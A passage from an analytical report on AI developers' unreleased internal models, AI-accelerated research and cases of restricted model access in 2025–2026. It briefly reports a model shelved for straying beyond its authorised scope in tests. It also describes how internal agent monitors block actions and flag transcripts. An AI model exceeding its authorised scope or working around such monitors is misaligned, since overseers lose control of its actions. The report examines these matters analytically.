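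A supplier can cause problems for a developer without refusing to serve it. Much of the capacity doesn't exist yet, and BOL News reports Anthropic's warning that its partners depend on loans to build data centres and buy chips. If lenders became more cautious, capacity could arrive late even if everyone wanted to keep their promises. A cloud company with too few chips for all its users would also have to decide whom to serve first, and might well choose its own researchers.

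Amazon and Google have good financial reasons not to obstruct Anthropic. Amazon owns close to 11% of Anthropic, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns nearly 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). At the price of the share sale, Amazon's stake was worth about $159 billion, more than the $110 billion Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon over ten years. A 7% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon about as much as it receives from the contract in an average year.

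Their shares don't let them give orders, though. Both companies hold Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires them and generally becomes ordinary voting stock only when they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of convertible notes and has promised to invest up to $15 billion more under certain conditions. Such a condition could give Amazon real power if it concerned model releases or access to models.

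Amazon and Google would lose perhaps a few billion dollars a year in resale fees if Anthropic stopped selling new models, but their shares in Anthropic would gain tens of billions if automated research made the company far more valuable. They therefore have little reason to use their power over Anthropic's chip supply to make it release a model.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI has filed to go public and is considering a listing next year, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026). Altman said OpenAI delayed the offering to deal with safety concerns, Business Today reports. Until it lists, OpenAI has to keep raising money privately. PitchBook's analysis suggests it will need a lot, putting the cash shortfall from its operations at $63 billion in 2027. OpenAI's investors currently seem to have more chances to refuse funding than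 Anthropic's do.

Revenue figures for Anthropic and OpenAI aren't directly comparable. When a customer spends a dollar on Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue and the reseller's fee as a cost. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, OpenAI treats Microsoft as the seller of its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and records only the part it receives, about 20 cents in the dollar. For the same customer spending through a cloud company, Anthropic can report up to five times as much revenue as OpenAI.

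The 20 cents also reflect a different relationship. Amazon and Google resell a service that belongs to Anthropic. Microsoft has a licence to use OpenAI's technology, so it can run the models itself and sell them as its own service. In May 2026 Microsoft put its total spending on OpenAI at more than $100 billion, according to The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*. That includes $13 billion of investment and the cost of building and running data centres for OpenAI.

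Under the terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft's rights to models meant only for internal deployment or research would end sooner than its rights to OpenAI's other models. Microsoft kept its rights to those other models and to OpenAI's products until 2032, including models built after OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. The announcement counted internal-only models as part of OpenAI's research, along with the confidential methods behind its models. Microsoft's rights to that research would end in 2030, or earlier if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI and a panel of independent experts agreed.

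Under those terms, OpenAI couldn't deny Microsoft rights to a model by keeping it in-house, but Microsoft's rights to an internal model would expire sooner than its rights to a released one. For example, OpenAI might build two equally good models in 2028, release one and keep the other for research. If the panel confirmed in 2029 that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to the research model immediately but keep its rights to the released one until 2032. The terms would therefore have given OpenAI a small extra reason to withhold its best models just when they became most valuable.

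The two companies have renegotiated their partnership several times, so these terms are better evidence of what a cloud partner can obtain than of what binds OpenAI today. They show that a supplier can bargain for access to unreleased models if it asks early enough and offers enough money. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, resell its models and rent it computing capacity, but these roles don't automatically give them such access, and either company would need a contract clause granting it.

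Giving Microsoft access would also do little to help anyone else, because Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI and would therefore have a reason to keep quiet about what it learned.

### Where customers could go

Anthropic warned investors that customers might spend less, switch to cheaper models or adopt open-source ones, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

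OpenAI's share of companies' AI use fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% by late 2025, when Anthropic had 32% and Google 20%, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). This shows that a leading developer can lose its position within two years, but it doesn't show that customers left. If companies' total AI use grew tenfold over that period, their use of OpenAI's models would have grown fivefold. OpenAI could have kept every original customer, and new customers may have chosen Claude.

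Some signs suggest that it is getting harder for customers to leave. In the third quarter of 2026, more than half of Anthropic's customers who spend at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025. A company that only sends requests to Claude through an API can try another model fairly easily. If its staff also work in Claude Code every day, switching means retraining them and rebuilding whatever they have set up there.

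Open-weight models are the hardest alternative for developers to take away, since a customer can keep running one whatever its maker later decides. Epoch AI has estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. This gap hardly matters to a developer that delays releasing a new model by two months. If it delays by a year while open-weight models keep improving at the same pace, customers will be able to download something better than the model it still sells, and it will have to cut its prices or accept losing many of them.

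The gap could widen if every leading developer withheld its models at once, because some open-weight developers distill released models and would have no new ones to learn from. The gap can also be larger in practice than the average on tests, for instance in long programming tasks or in the security guarantees that a bank needs. A hospital that takes nine months to approve new software would need that long to switch to any alternative, however good the free models are.

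Customers could therefore replace a developer's older models fairly soon, and Anthropic could go without many of its customers for two or three years. In Emerson's terms, neither side depends heavily on the other in the short run, so neither can demand much. A customer can get cheaper tokens by threatening to leave, but to get Anthropic to release a model it is using for research, the customer would have to persuade a company with $237 billion that losing the account matters before 2029.

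## Developers' disclosures: how far unreleased models run ahead and what they are used for

Customers who object to losing a model need some idea of what they are missing. Most of what outsiders know about unreleased models comes from the developers, who mention a date in a system card or describe a model in a risk report. Journalists and one team of outside evaluators have added a little.

### How long models stay in-house

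The table gives the earliest internal use known to outsiders. Staff probably had some of these models sooner, so the actual waits before release may be longer.

| Model | Earliest known internal use | Outside access | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | About September 2022 | General release in March 2023 | About 6 months |
| Mathematics-olympiad model (OpenAI) | By early August 2025 | None then, with release still months away | Unknown |
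| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | Limited release on 7 April 2026; general release in June, by Amodei's account | 6 weeks to limited release, about 4 months to general release |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | By mid-July 2026 | None by 5 November 2026 | At least 3½ months |
| Model 3 (Anthropic) | August or September 2026 | None by 5 November 2026 | At least 1 month |
| Model 4 (Anthropic) | September or October 2026 | None by 5 November 2026 | Unknown |
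| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | By September 2026 | OpenAI shelved a release planned for October | Unknown |
| Model behind 722 mathematics manuscripts (OpenAI) | By 6 October 2026 | None by 24 November 2026 | At least 7 weeks |
| Research version of Claude (Anthropic) | By 24 November 2026 | None by that date | Unknown |

Mythos has the best-documented history. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic first deployed it internally on 24 February. A data leak revealed it a month later, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to give some organisations early access so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. The four-month gap before general release is approximate because Amodei has said the hold ended in June, but the post, written about four months after the first internal use, still described Mythos as unreleased.

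Models 2, 3 and 4 are codenames. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published the codenames on 5 November after an investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* dates the end of training to July for Model 2, August to September for Model 3 and September to October for Model 4. The table uses those months for Models 3 and 4, although internal use often starts before training ends.

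Anthropic has released other models since, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Outsiders can't tell from the codenames whether either is a later version of Model 3 or Model 4. If one is, customers waited only a month or two for it.

Fewer dates are available for OpenAI. The company published the 722 manuscripts in October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and on 24 November Mills still described the model behind its mathematical results as unreleased. She grouped it with the version of Claude behind the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In both cases outsiders know when a result appeared, which may have been long after staff began using the model.

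GPT-4 took six months to reach the public and Mythos about four, but this is not enough to conclude that waits are getting shorter, because the comparison leaves out every model that is still in-house. Suppose a developer has released two models after two months each and has held two others for eight months so far. The average wait is two months for the released models but at least five for all four. Any estimate of the trend has to include unreleased models, counting their time in-house so far as a minimum wait.

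Acharya and Delaney argued in 2025 that developers increasingly have internal systems well ahead of anything the public can use. They worried that these models would be the first to develop dangerous skills, such as designing biological weapons, while policymakers and auditors couldn't see them. Because the models also help build their successors, a security failure in one could affect later generations. They wanted more outside oversight of these models and better protection against theft.

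Their main example was the olympiad model, and one model can't establish a trend. METR also found a model at Anthropic called "Unreleased 2022", so the practice is at least four years old. Many more cases are known from 2026, but developers also disclosed more that year, partly because evaluators and journalists asked for it. The growing list is therefore weak evidence that developers withhold more than they used to.

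### Months behind and capability behind

The gap in capability between internal and public models can grow even if the delay before release stays the same, and a table of release dates would not show this. Suppose a developer always releases a model four months after its staff start using it. If its models improve by 15 points a year on some index, the public is 5 points behind. If improvement speeds up to 30 points a year, the public is 10 points behind.

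A few points can also matter a great deal in practice. A model that gets each step of a task right 98% of the time finishes a 100-step task without a mistake 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time does so 37% of the time. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but a company could hand far more work to the second.

A developer's release dates may overstate how long customers wait for a capability, because customers can switch to a competitor. If Anthropic used Mythos internally for a year before releasing it, but a competitor released an equally good model two months into that year, customers of both companies would be only two months behind Anthropic's staff.

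The same model can also do more inside a company than outside it. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, said that AI companies use perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power on their AI systems as ordinary users do. This figure is a loose guess, but releasing a model clearly doesn't give a small firm the means to run thousands of copies of it.

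Very little evidence exists on how much better the unreleased models are. In August Anthropic described Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. By late November Mills's sources were calling the unreleased models at both companies "far more powerful" than the public ones. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Anthropic finished training Models 3 and 4 in between. But Mills's sources were alarmed about releasing these models, and neither description includes a score.

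### Reasons for a long gap

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory versions of models that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* reported that the company considered Model 2 too powerful to release, but Anthropic didn't give that reason. Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thought Model 2 might be highly specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or too useful to competitors.

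GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a delay for safety. OpenAI shelved it because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic told Mills that it had also delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work. A delay at that stage postpones internal use as well, so it doesn't widen the gap between the company and its customers.

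Cost and unfinished training, like caution, can keep a model unreleased. A large model may cost too much to sell, as one of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected. An early snapshot may write good code but still give unreliable answers. Its developer could train it for months more and release only the finished model, which would give customers most of the snapshot's abilities.

A developer is hoarding a model if it has finished the model, judged it safe to release and has enough chips to serve it, but still refuses to sell it. No model in the table is known to meet all these conditions. But the reason for a delay doesn't change what customers can do in the meantime, and a developer may still use the model heavily itself, as Anthropic did with Model 2, which it never meant to sell. The reason mainly helps to predict how long the delay will last. A safety delay should end if the safeguards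 improve, while an exploratory model may never be released.

Anthropic did not run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it had no plans to release it, Xataka reports. This directly supports the argument by Stix and colleagues that developers have less reason to test a model that only staff will see. Anthropic still reviewed Model 2 before approving it for internal use and found it no worse aligned than Mythos 5. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review process for models before internal deployment.

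### What the models do inside

Axios reported that Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 and Model 2 for coding, longer autonomous tasks, and generating data. If a model that generates training data has an unnoticed fault, its successor can learn that fault from the data.

In September Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of its research is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement.

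At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task while a person directs it closely. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution by itself.

Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, which leaves roughly two-thirds at AL3, where AI collaborates under close direction. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

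The 26% is a share of work, and it doesn't mean that research is 26% faster or that Claude supplies a quarter of the ideas. If the shares reflect how long the work would take people, and Claude finished its 26% instantly while the rest took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the old time, making it 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from the work in which Claude only assists.

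Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for such an index and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model that overrates its own work would inflate the number. But if Anthropic used the same rating method in February and August, a constant bias wouldn't explain the rise from under 1% to 26%.

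In August, about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Monitoring software checked every action before an agent could take it and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 over the month. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Most of those went to further automated checks, and people looked at about 50 of the most urgent. Customers, who find many of the faults in released models, had no part in these checks.

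In autumn 2025, Altman set OpenAI the goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips (quoted in Pistillo). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities.

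That definition describes a capable assistant. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' *successful* tasks lasting four to eight hours still required human intervention. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help, and any failures would lower that share further.

### How much faster research has become

Anthropic's early evidence on research speed was weak. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the company's February assessment relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic's models had become too good at autonomous work for most of its tests to measure their capabilities.

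In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also reported no sustained doubling, and Mowshowitz gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5x. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put the speed-up at about 1.7x.

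METR's investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, produced a higher figure. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores came from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. After also considering other evidence, METR put the speed-up at about 2x but wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x.

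Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the 1.7x and 1.9x figures differ because METR included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise as fast as before. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Outsiders were underestimating the pace of progress because their data lacked the newest models.

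METR's result doesn't quite contradict Anthropic's August statement, because METR compared the present with the past, whereas Anthropic compared research with AI to research without it. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the old speed was 1 and the new speed is 2, other causes account for 0.2 of the increase, and without AI the speed would be 1.2. Research with AI is then 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7 times as fast as without it. AI already gave some help before October 2025, so the true figure is probably a little higher. On METR's central numbers, AI hasn't quite doubled the speed of research at Anthropic, but a doubling is quite possible.

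The estimate also depends on when the faster period began. In April Anthropic calculated that growth in its index had sped up by 1.86x if the break was placed at Opus 4.5, and by 4.28x if it was placed at Opus 4.6. Mythos came soon after Opus 4.6 and was such a large improvement that it dominated the shorter period. METR's result is less sensitive to one good release because it covers a longer period and more models.

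METR also cautioned that the tests favour tasks with easily checked answers, and that models may have improved less at messier work. It added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and multi-step tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. A developer that improved mainly at coding would seem to progress faster on Anthropic's index, though Todd thinks coding matters more for automating research.

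Employees' estimates are much higher. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported in October that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these quick Slack polls very weak evidence. Even if the 12x were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up by less. If half of a project's time went to work that AI speeds up 12-fold and the other half to waiting for experiments to finish, the project would take 54% of its former time, making it about 1.8 times as fast.

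People disagree about how much individual productivity must rise to double overall progress. In the spring, Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly 40x, ten times the gain of about 4x it was then seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that speeding up researchers' labour 40-fold would much more than double progress, and guessed that about 5x would be enough. METR's result favours the lower figure, since progress nearly doubled when even the staff's own estimates of their productivity gain had reached only 12x. However, Redwood also doubted the original 4x figure, and nobody has measured that gain properly.

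It is harder to say whether the speed-up will continue. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of chips, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of these obstacles changed several times during the investigation. It also learned that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, though there were some signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

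### Why outsiders have to take so much on trust

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that doing so requires evidence from inside the companies. A developer therefore controls most of the evidence about how far ahead its unreleased models are. It can mention a model to win a mathematical argument or impress investors, and not mention one that would worry regulators.

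METR's investigation only partly solved this problem. Anthropic gave it internal test scores, computing data and about 15 interviews with staff. In return, Anthropic could remove anything from the public version of METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions prevent readers from checking the most important parts of METR's argument.

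METR has some protection against pressure from the companies it evaluates. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its work, though developers do give it free access to models. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration. That makes its finding somewhat more believable than if the team had predicted it.

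Anthropic has since accepted stronger terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish assessments without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data and some details of its models' design. This could produce regular outside figures for Anthropic, but so far no independent series compares any company's internal and public models over time.

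### Measuring whether the gap is widening

A useful record of how far internal models are ahead of public ones would require an evaluator with access to the best model each developer uses internally. On the same day every month, the evaluator would give that model and the best public model the same tests, with the same tools and computing budget. Repeating the comparison with each company's usual computing budget would show how much of its advantage comes from having more chips.

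The evaluator could then publish two gaps, one in capability and one in months, without revealing how any model works. Suppose the best internal model scores 160 in January and the best public one scores 155. In July the scores are 175 and 165, so the capability gap has grown from 5 points to 10. To find the gap in months, the evaluator would check when an internal model first reached the public model's current score. If the developer's staff first had a model that scored 155 the previous September and one that scored 165 in March, customers were four months behind on both dates, even though the capability gap had grown.

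The tests would have to be hard enough that even the best models fall well short of a perfect score, with some questions kept secret so that developers couldn't train on them. A single jump like the one with Mythos wouldn't prove a trend. But if the gap in points kept growing for several months by more than the tests' margin of error, developers' own models would be getting further ahead of the ones their customers can use. If the gap in months grew as well, faster progress alone couldn't explain it, and developers would be taking longer to share their models.

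## Case reports: what happened when access was limited or withdrawn

Customers who know how far behind they are may still be unable to do anything about it. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and the US government limited or cut off access to models several times. In most of these cases, outsiders can see what the affected customers did and whether the developer gave way.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

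When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Instead, it offered defenders access through a security programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

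The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Maintainers of open-source software could apply. Everyone else had to use an older Claude model or a competitor's.

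Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organisations if divided equally. After that, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. A partner that left while usage was free would have cost Anthropic no revenue and freed some of Anthropic's chips, so the partners had almost no leverage as customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had plenty of leverage because they supply Anthropic with computing power and resell its models.

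The list of partners is also weak evidence against foreclosure as Anthropic's main motive. Google and Microsoft both compete with Anthropic, and a developer that mainly wanted to keep Mythos from its competitors would probably not have started with them. The evidence is weak because the partners got the model for defensive security work and Google owns a large stake in Anthropic.

Organisations outside the programme still got some benefit, because when a partner fixes a flaw in Linux, everyone who runs Linux is safer. But a company that wasn't invited couldn't have Mythos check its own code, and it learned about the model mostly from Anthropic. The partners agreed to share what they found with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

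Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the programme a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models. OpenAI had set a partial precedent in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, then published it nine months later. Hardly any businesses depended on OpenAI's models then, but by 2026 a company without access to Mythos had reason to worry about how its competitors were using it.

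Anthropic widened access, but there is no sign that outsiders forced it to. In April it said it wanted to offer models of this class at scale once it had safeguards that blocked their most dangerous outputs, and in June it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing members into it. Small security firms that probably wouldn't have been invited can apply, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

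### Google's Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, and gave it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. The Standard reports that Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the company's programme for this purpose, which offers early access to governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* adds a "trusted group of Google Cloud customers". A company that already bought cloud services from Google may therefore have had a better chance of getting access.

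The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), though free users of Gemini still couldn't get it (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*). Google had planned a phased release from the start, so the wider release wasn't a change of course either.

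Customers who couldn't get Argon in those two weeks did not lose much. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Argon the same overall score as OpenAI's Astra. Google had more to lose by waiting. The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* describes the wider release as an attempt to recover ground from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Argon's low price is consistent with that. At the introductory rate of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, a job that reads 10 million tokens and writes 2 million cost $40, compared with $500 on Mythos Preview. Google planned to double Argon's price after 30 November, which would raise the cost of the job to $80.

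Thousands of Google employees had used Argon, according to *Google Begins Gemini 4 Argon Rollout With Access Limited To Paying Users* (2026). Teams that used it in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, submitted over 35% more code written by AI agents and had to undo almost a third fewer changes. Google still sold the model, so a company can evidently find a model valuable internally without wanting to keep it to itself, at least while a competitor sells something equally good. But help with coding is worth much less to a developer than a model that could run its research.

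Google gives vetted defenders a version of Argon with special cybersecurity abilities that ordinary customers don't get. In October, Google said it would admit hundreds more organisations to Fairwind.

### Limits on AI research

The Decoder reported that Anthropic throttles its released models when they are used for work on rival AI development. This affects a narrower group. A company that trains its own models would notice the throttling, unlike a hospital or law firm. It could switch to OpenAI, Google or an open-weight model for that part of its work, or try to disguise the work as ordinary programming.

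Customers can only complain about a limit they can detect. Suppose a research team gives a model 20 tasks, of which it would normally complete 60%, and a hidden limit lowers the rate to 45%. The team expects 12 successes and gets 9. Even without the limit, it would get 9 or fewer about 13% of the time, so it couldn't be sure anything had changed. It would need many more tasks, or a second account without the limit, to find out. If the developer announces the limit, customers can at least compare the limited model with what competitors offer.

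No customer is known to have persuaded Anthropic to lift these limits, and Anthropic least wants to help the companies that have the strongest reason to ask.

### Windsurf and Cursor

Deployers that build on someone else's model can lose access to it altogether. In June 2025, with less than five days' notice, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude that it sold to Windsurf, a coding tool similar to Cursor. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

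Windsurf looked for capacity from other companies that served Claude, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. These measures kept the product running, but users had chosen Windsurf partly because Claude was built in. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, bought what was left of the company, and Anthropic restored access. Windsurf got Claude back because its owner changed, and its threat to take its business elsewhere seems to have had little effect.

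Cursor faced a similar cutoff a year later, on better terms. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, saying it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. According to the statement, Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

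OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the maximum notice the contract allowed, 76 days. During that time Cursor kept the models it already had but would get no new ones, including Astra. Its users could still connect their own OpenAI accounts and pay the standard price.

IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the withdrawal as commercially advantageous to OpenAI, which sells its own coding tool, Codex. According to IDC, the withdrawal turned access to models into "a competitive instrument". OpenAI's distrust of Musk's companies and its interest in promoting Codex were both reasons to withdraw access, so we can't tell from the decision alone which mattered more.

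OpenAI never carried out the threat. On 12 November, it extended Cursor's access without setting a new cutoff date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies had made the agreement possible.

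Nobody outside the two companies knows what those protections are or who paid whom. If they stop SpaceX from training Grok on OpenAI's outputs, OpenAI got much of what it wanted from the cut-off and kept a large customer. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays speculation by the news site TechCrunch about the companies' motives. OpenAI wants more revenue before it lists its shares. SpaceX may not have wanted to lose OpenAI's models from a product that had cost it $60 billion. SpaceX might also like OpenAI to rent its data centres, as Anthropic does for a reported $1.25 billion a month.

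If that last guess is right, this is a case of supplier leverage. A contract the size of Anthropic's would be worth $15 billion a year to SpaceX, and OpenAI would get computing power it needs. There's no evidence that the two companies made such a deal. But even without one, Cursor was in a far stronger position than most deployers. Unlike a startup that pays for access with a credit card, it had about a quarter of the market for AI coding tools, a new owner that could wait, and a contract with a notice period.

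### A powerful customer that couldn't get its way

In February 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might let an enemy spy on or sabotage military systems.

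Government contracts brought in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. On 2025 revenue of $4.58 billion, that is less than $46 million, so even a customer as powerful as the government could do the company little harm just by taking its business elsewhere.

The designation was more dangerous because it could also drive away companies that sell to the military. Suppose such companies brought in 10% of Anthropic's revenue and half of that revenue disappeared because they stopped using Claude. Anthropic would lose 5% of its revenue, at least five times as much as it would lose from the government's own contracts. An ordinary customer, such as a bank, can cancel its own account but can't make its suppliers cancel theirs.

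Anthropic kept both restrictions and went to court. Its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, so new business outweighed whatever the dispute had cost it. A different developer might have given in, especially one that sold mostly to governments. The Defense Department used its position to ask for fewer restrictions, which shows that a powerful customer doesn't necessarily want a developer to be more careful.

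### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June the government restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just released, and Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. The White House also asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI then released in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

Customers and investors objected. Aaron Levie, head of the document-storage company Box, called the intervention one of the most important changes in AI in four years, and argued that competition between developers had driven their rapid progress. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky thought investors might value AI companies lower if the government could delay their best products. Mark Pincus, who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear rules but that it was hard to build with "a moving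 target". Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, was less hostile, and thought government involvement was important as long as it balanced safety and access well.

These complaints were aimed at Washington, since Anthropic wanted to sell the models. Cancelling their accounts would have done customers little good, because it would have punished the company that was on their side. They had to lobby instead. Some had influence that most customers lack, and they found an ally in David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, who said publicly that restricting access risked undercutting the President's strategy.

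The government soon allowed Mythos to return for some users, with Fable expected to follow. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited Anthropic's cooperation, writing in a letter that its work with officials had "yielded significant progress". The protests may also have helped, but no public evidence shows how much. The Standard later described the suspension as brief and reported that the government had since set up a voluntary process for vetting powerful models before release.

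Anthropic resisted the government in February but complied in June. The difference in what it stood to lose would be enough to explain this. In the first dispute the government threatened to end its own purchases and perhaps those of its contractors, while in the second it could keep Anthropic's best models off the market entirely. Anthropic may also have found the second demand easier to accept because it concerned security, and the company had itself asked for stronger safeguards there.

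Some customers had already found cheaper alternatives. Several Chinese models were near the top of the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Axios attributes their rise to cost, so not all of it should be counted as a reaction to the suspension. Two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American ones on cybersecurity. If those evaluations were right, withdrawing the American models kept less capability from attackers than the government may have hoped.

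### Fable and its data terms

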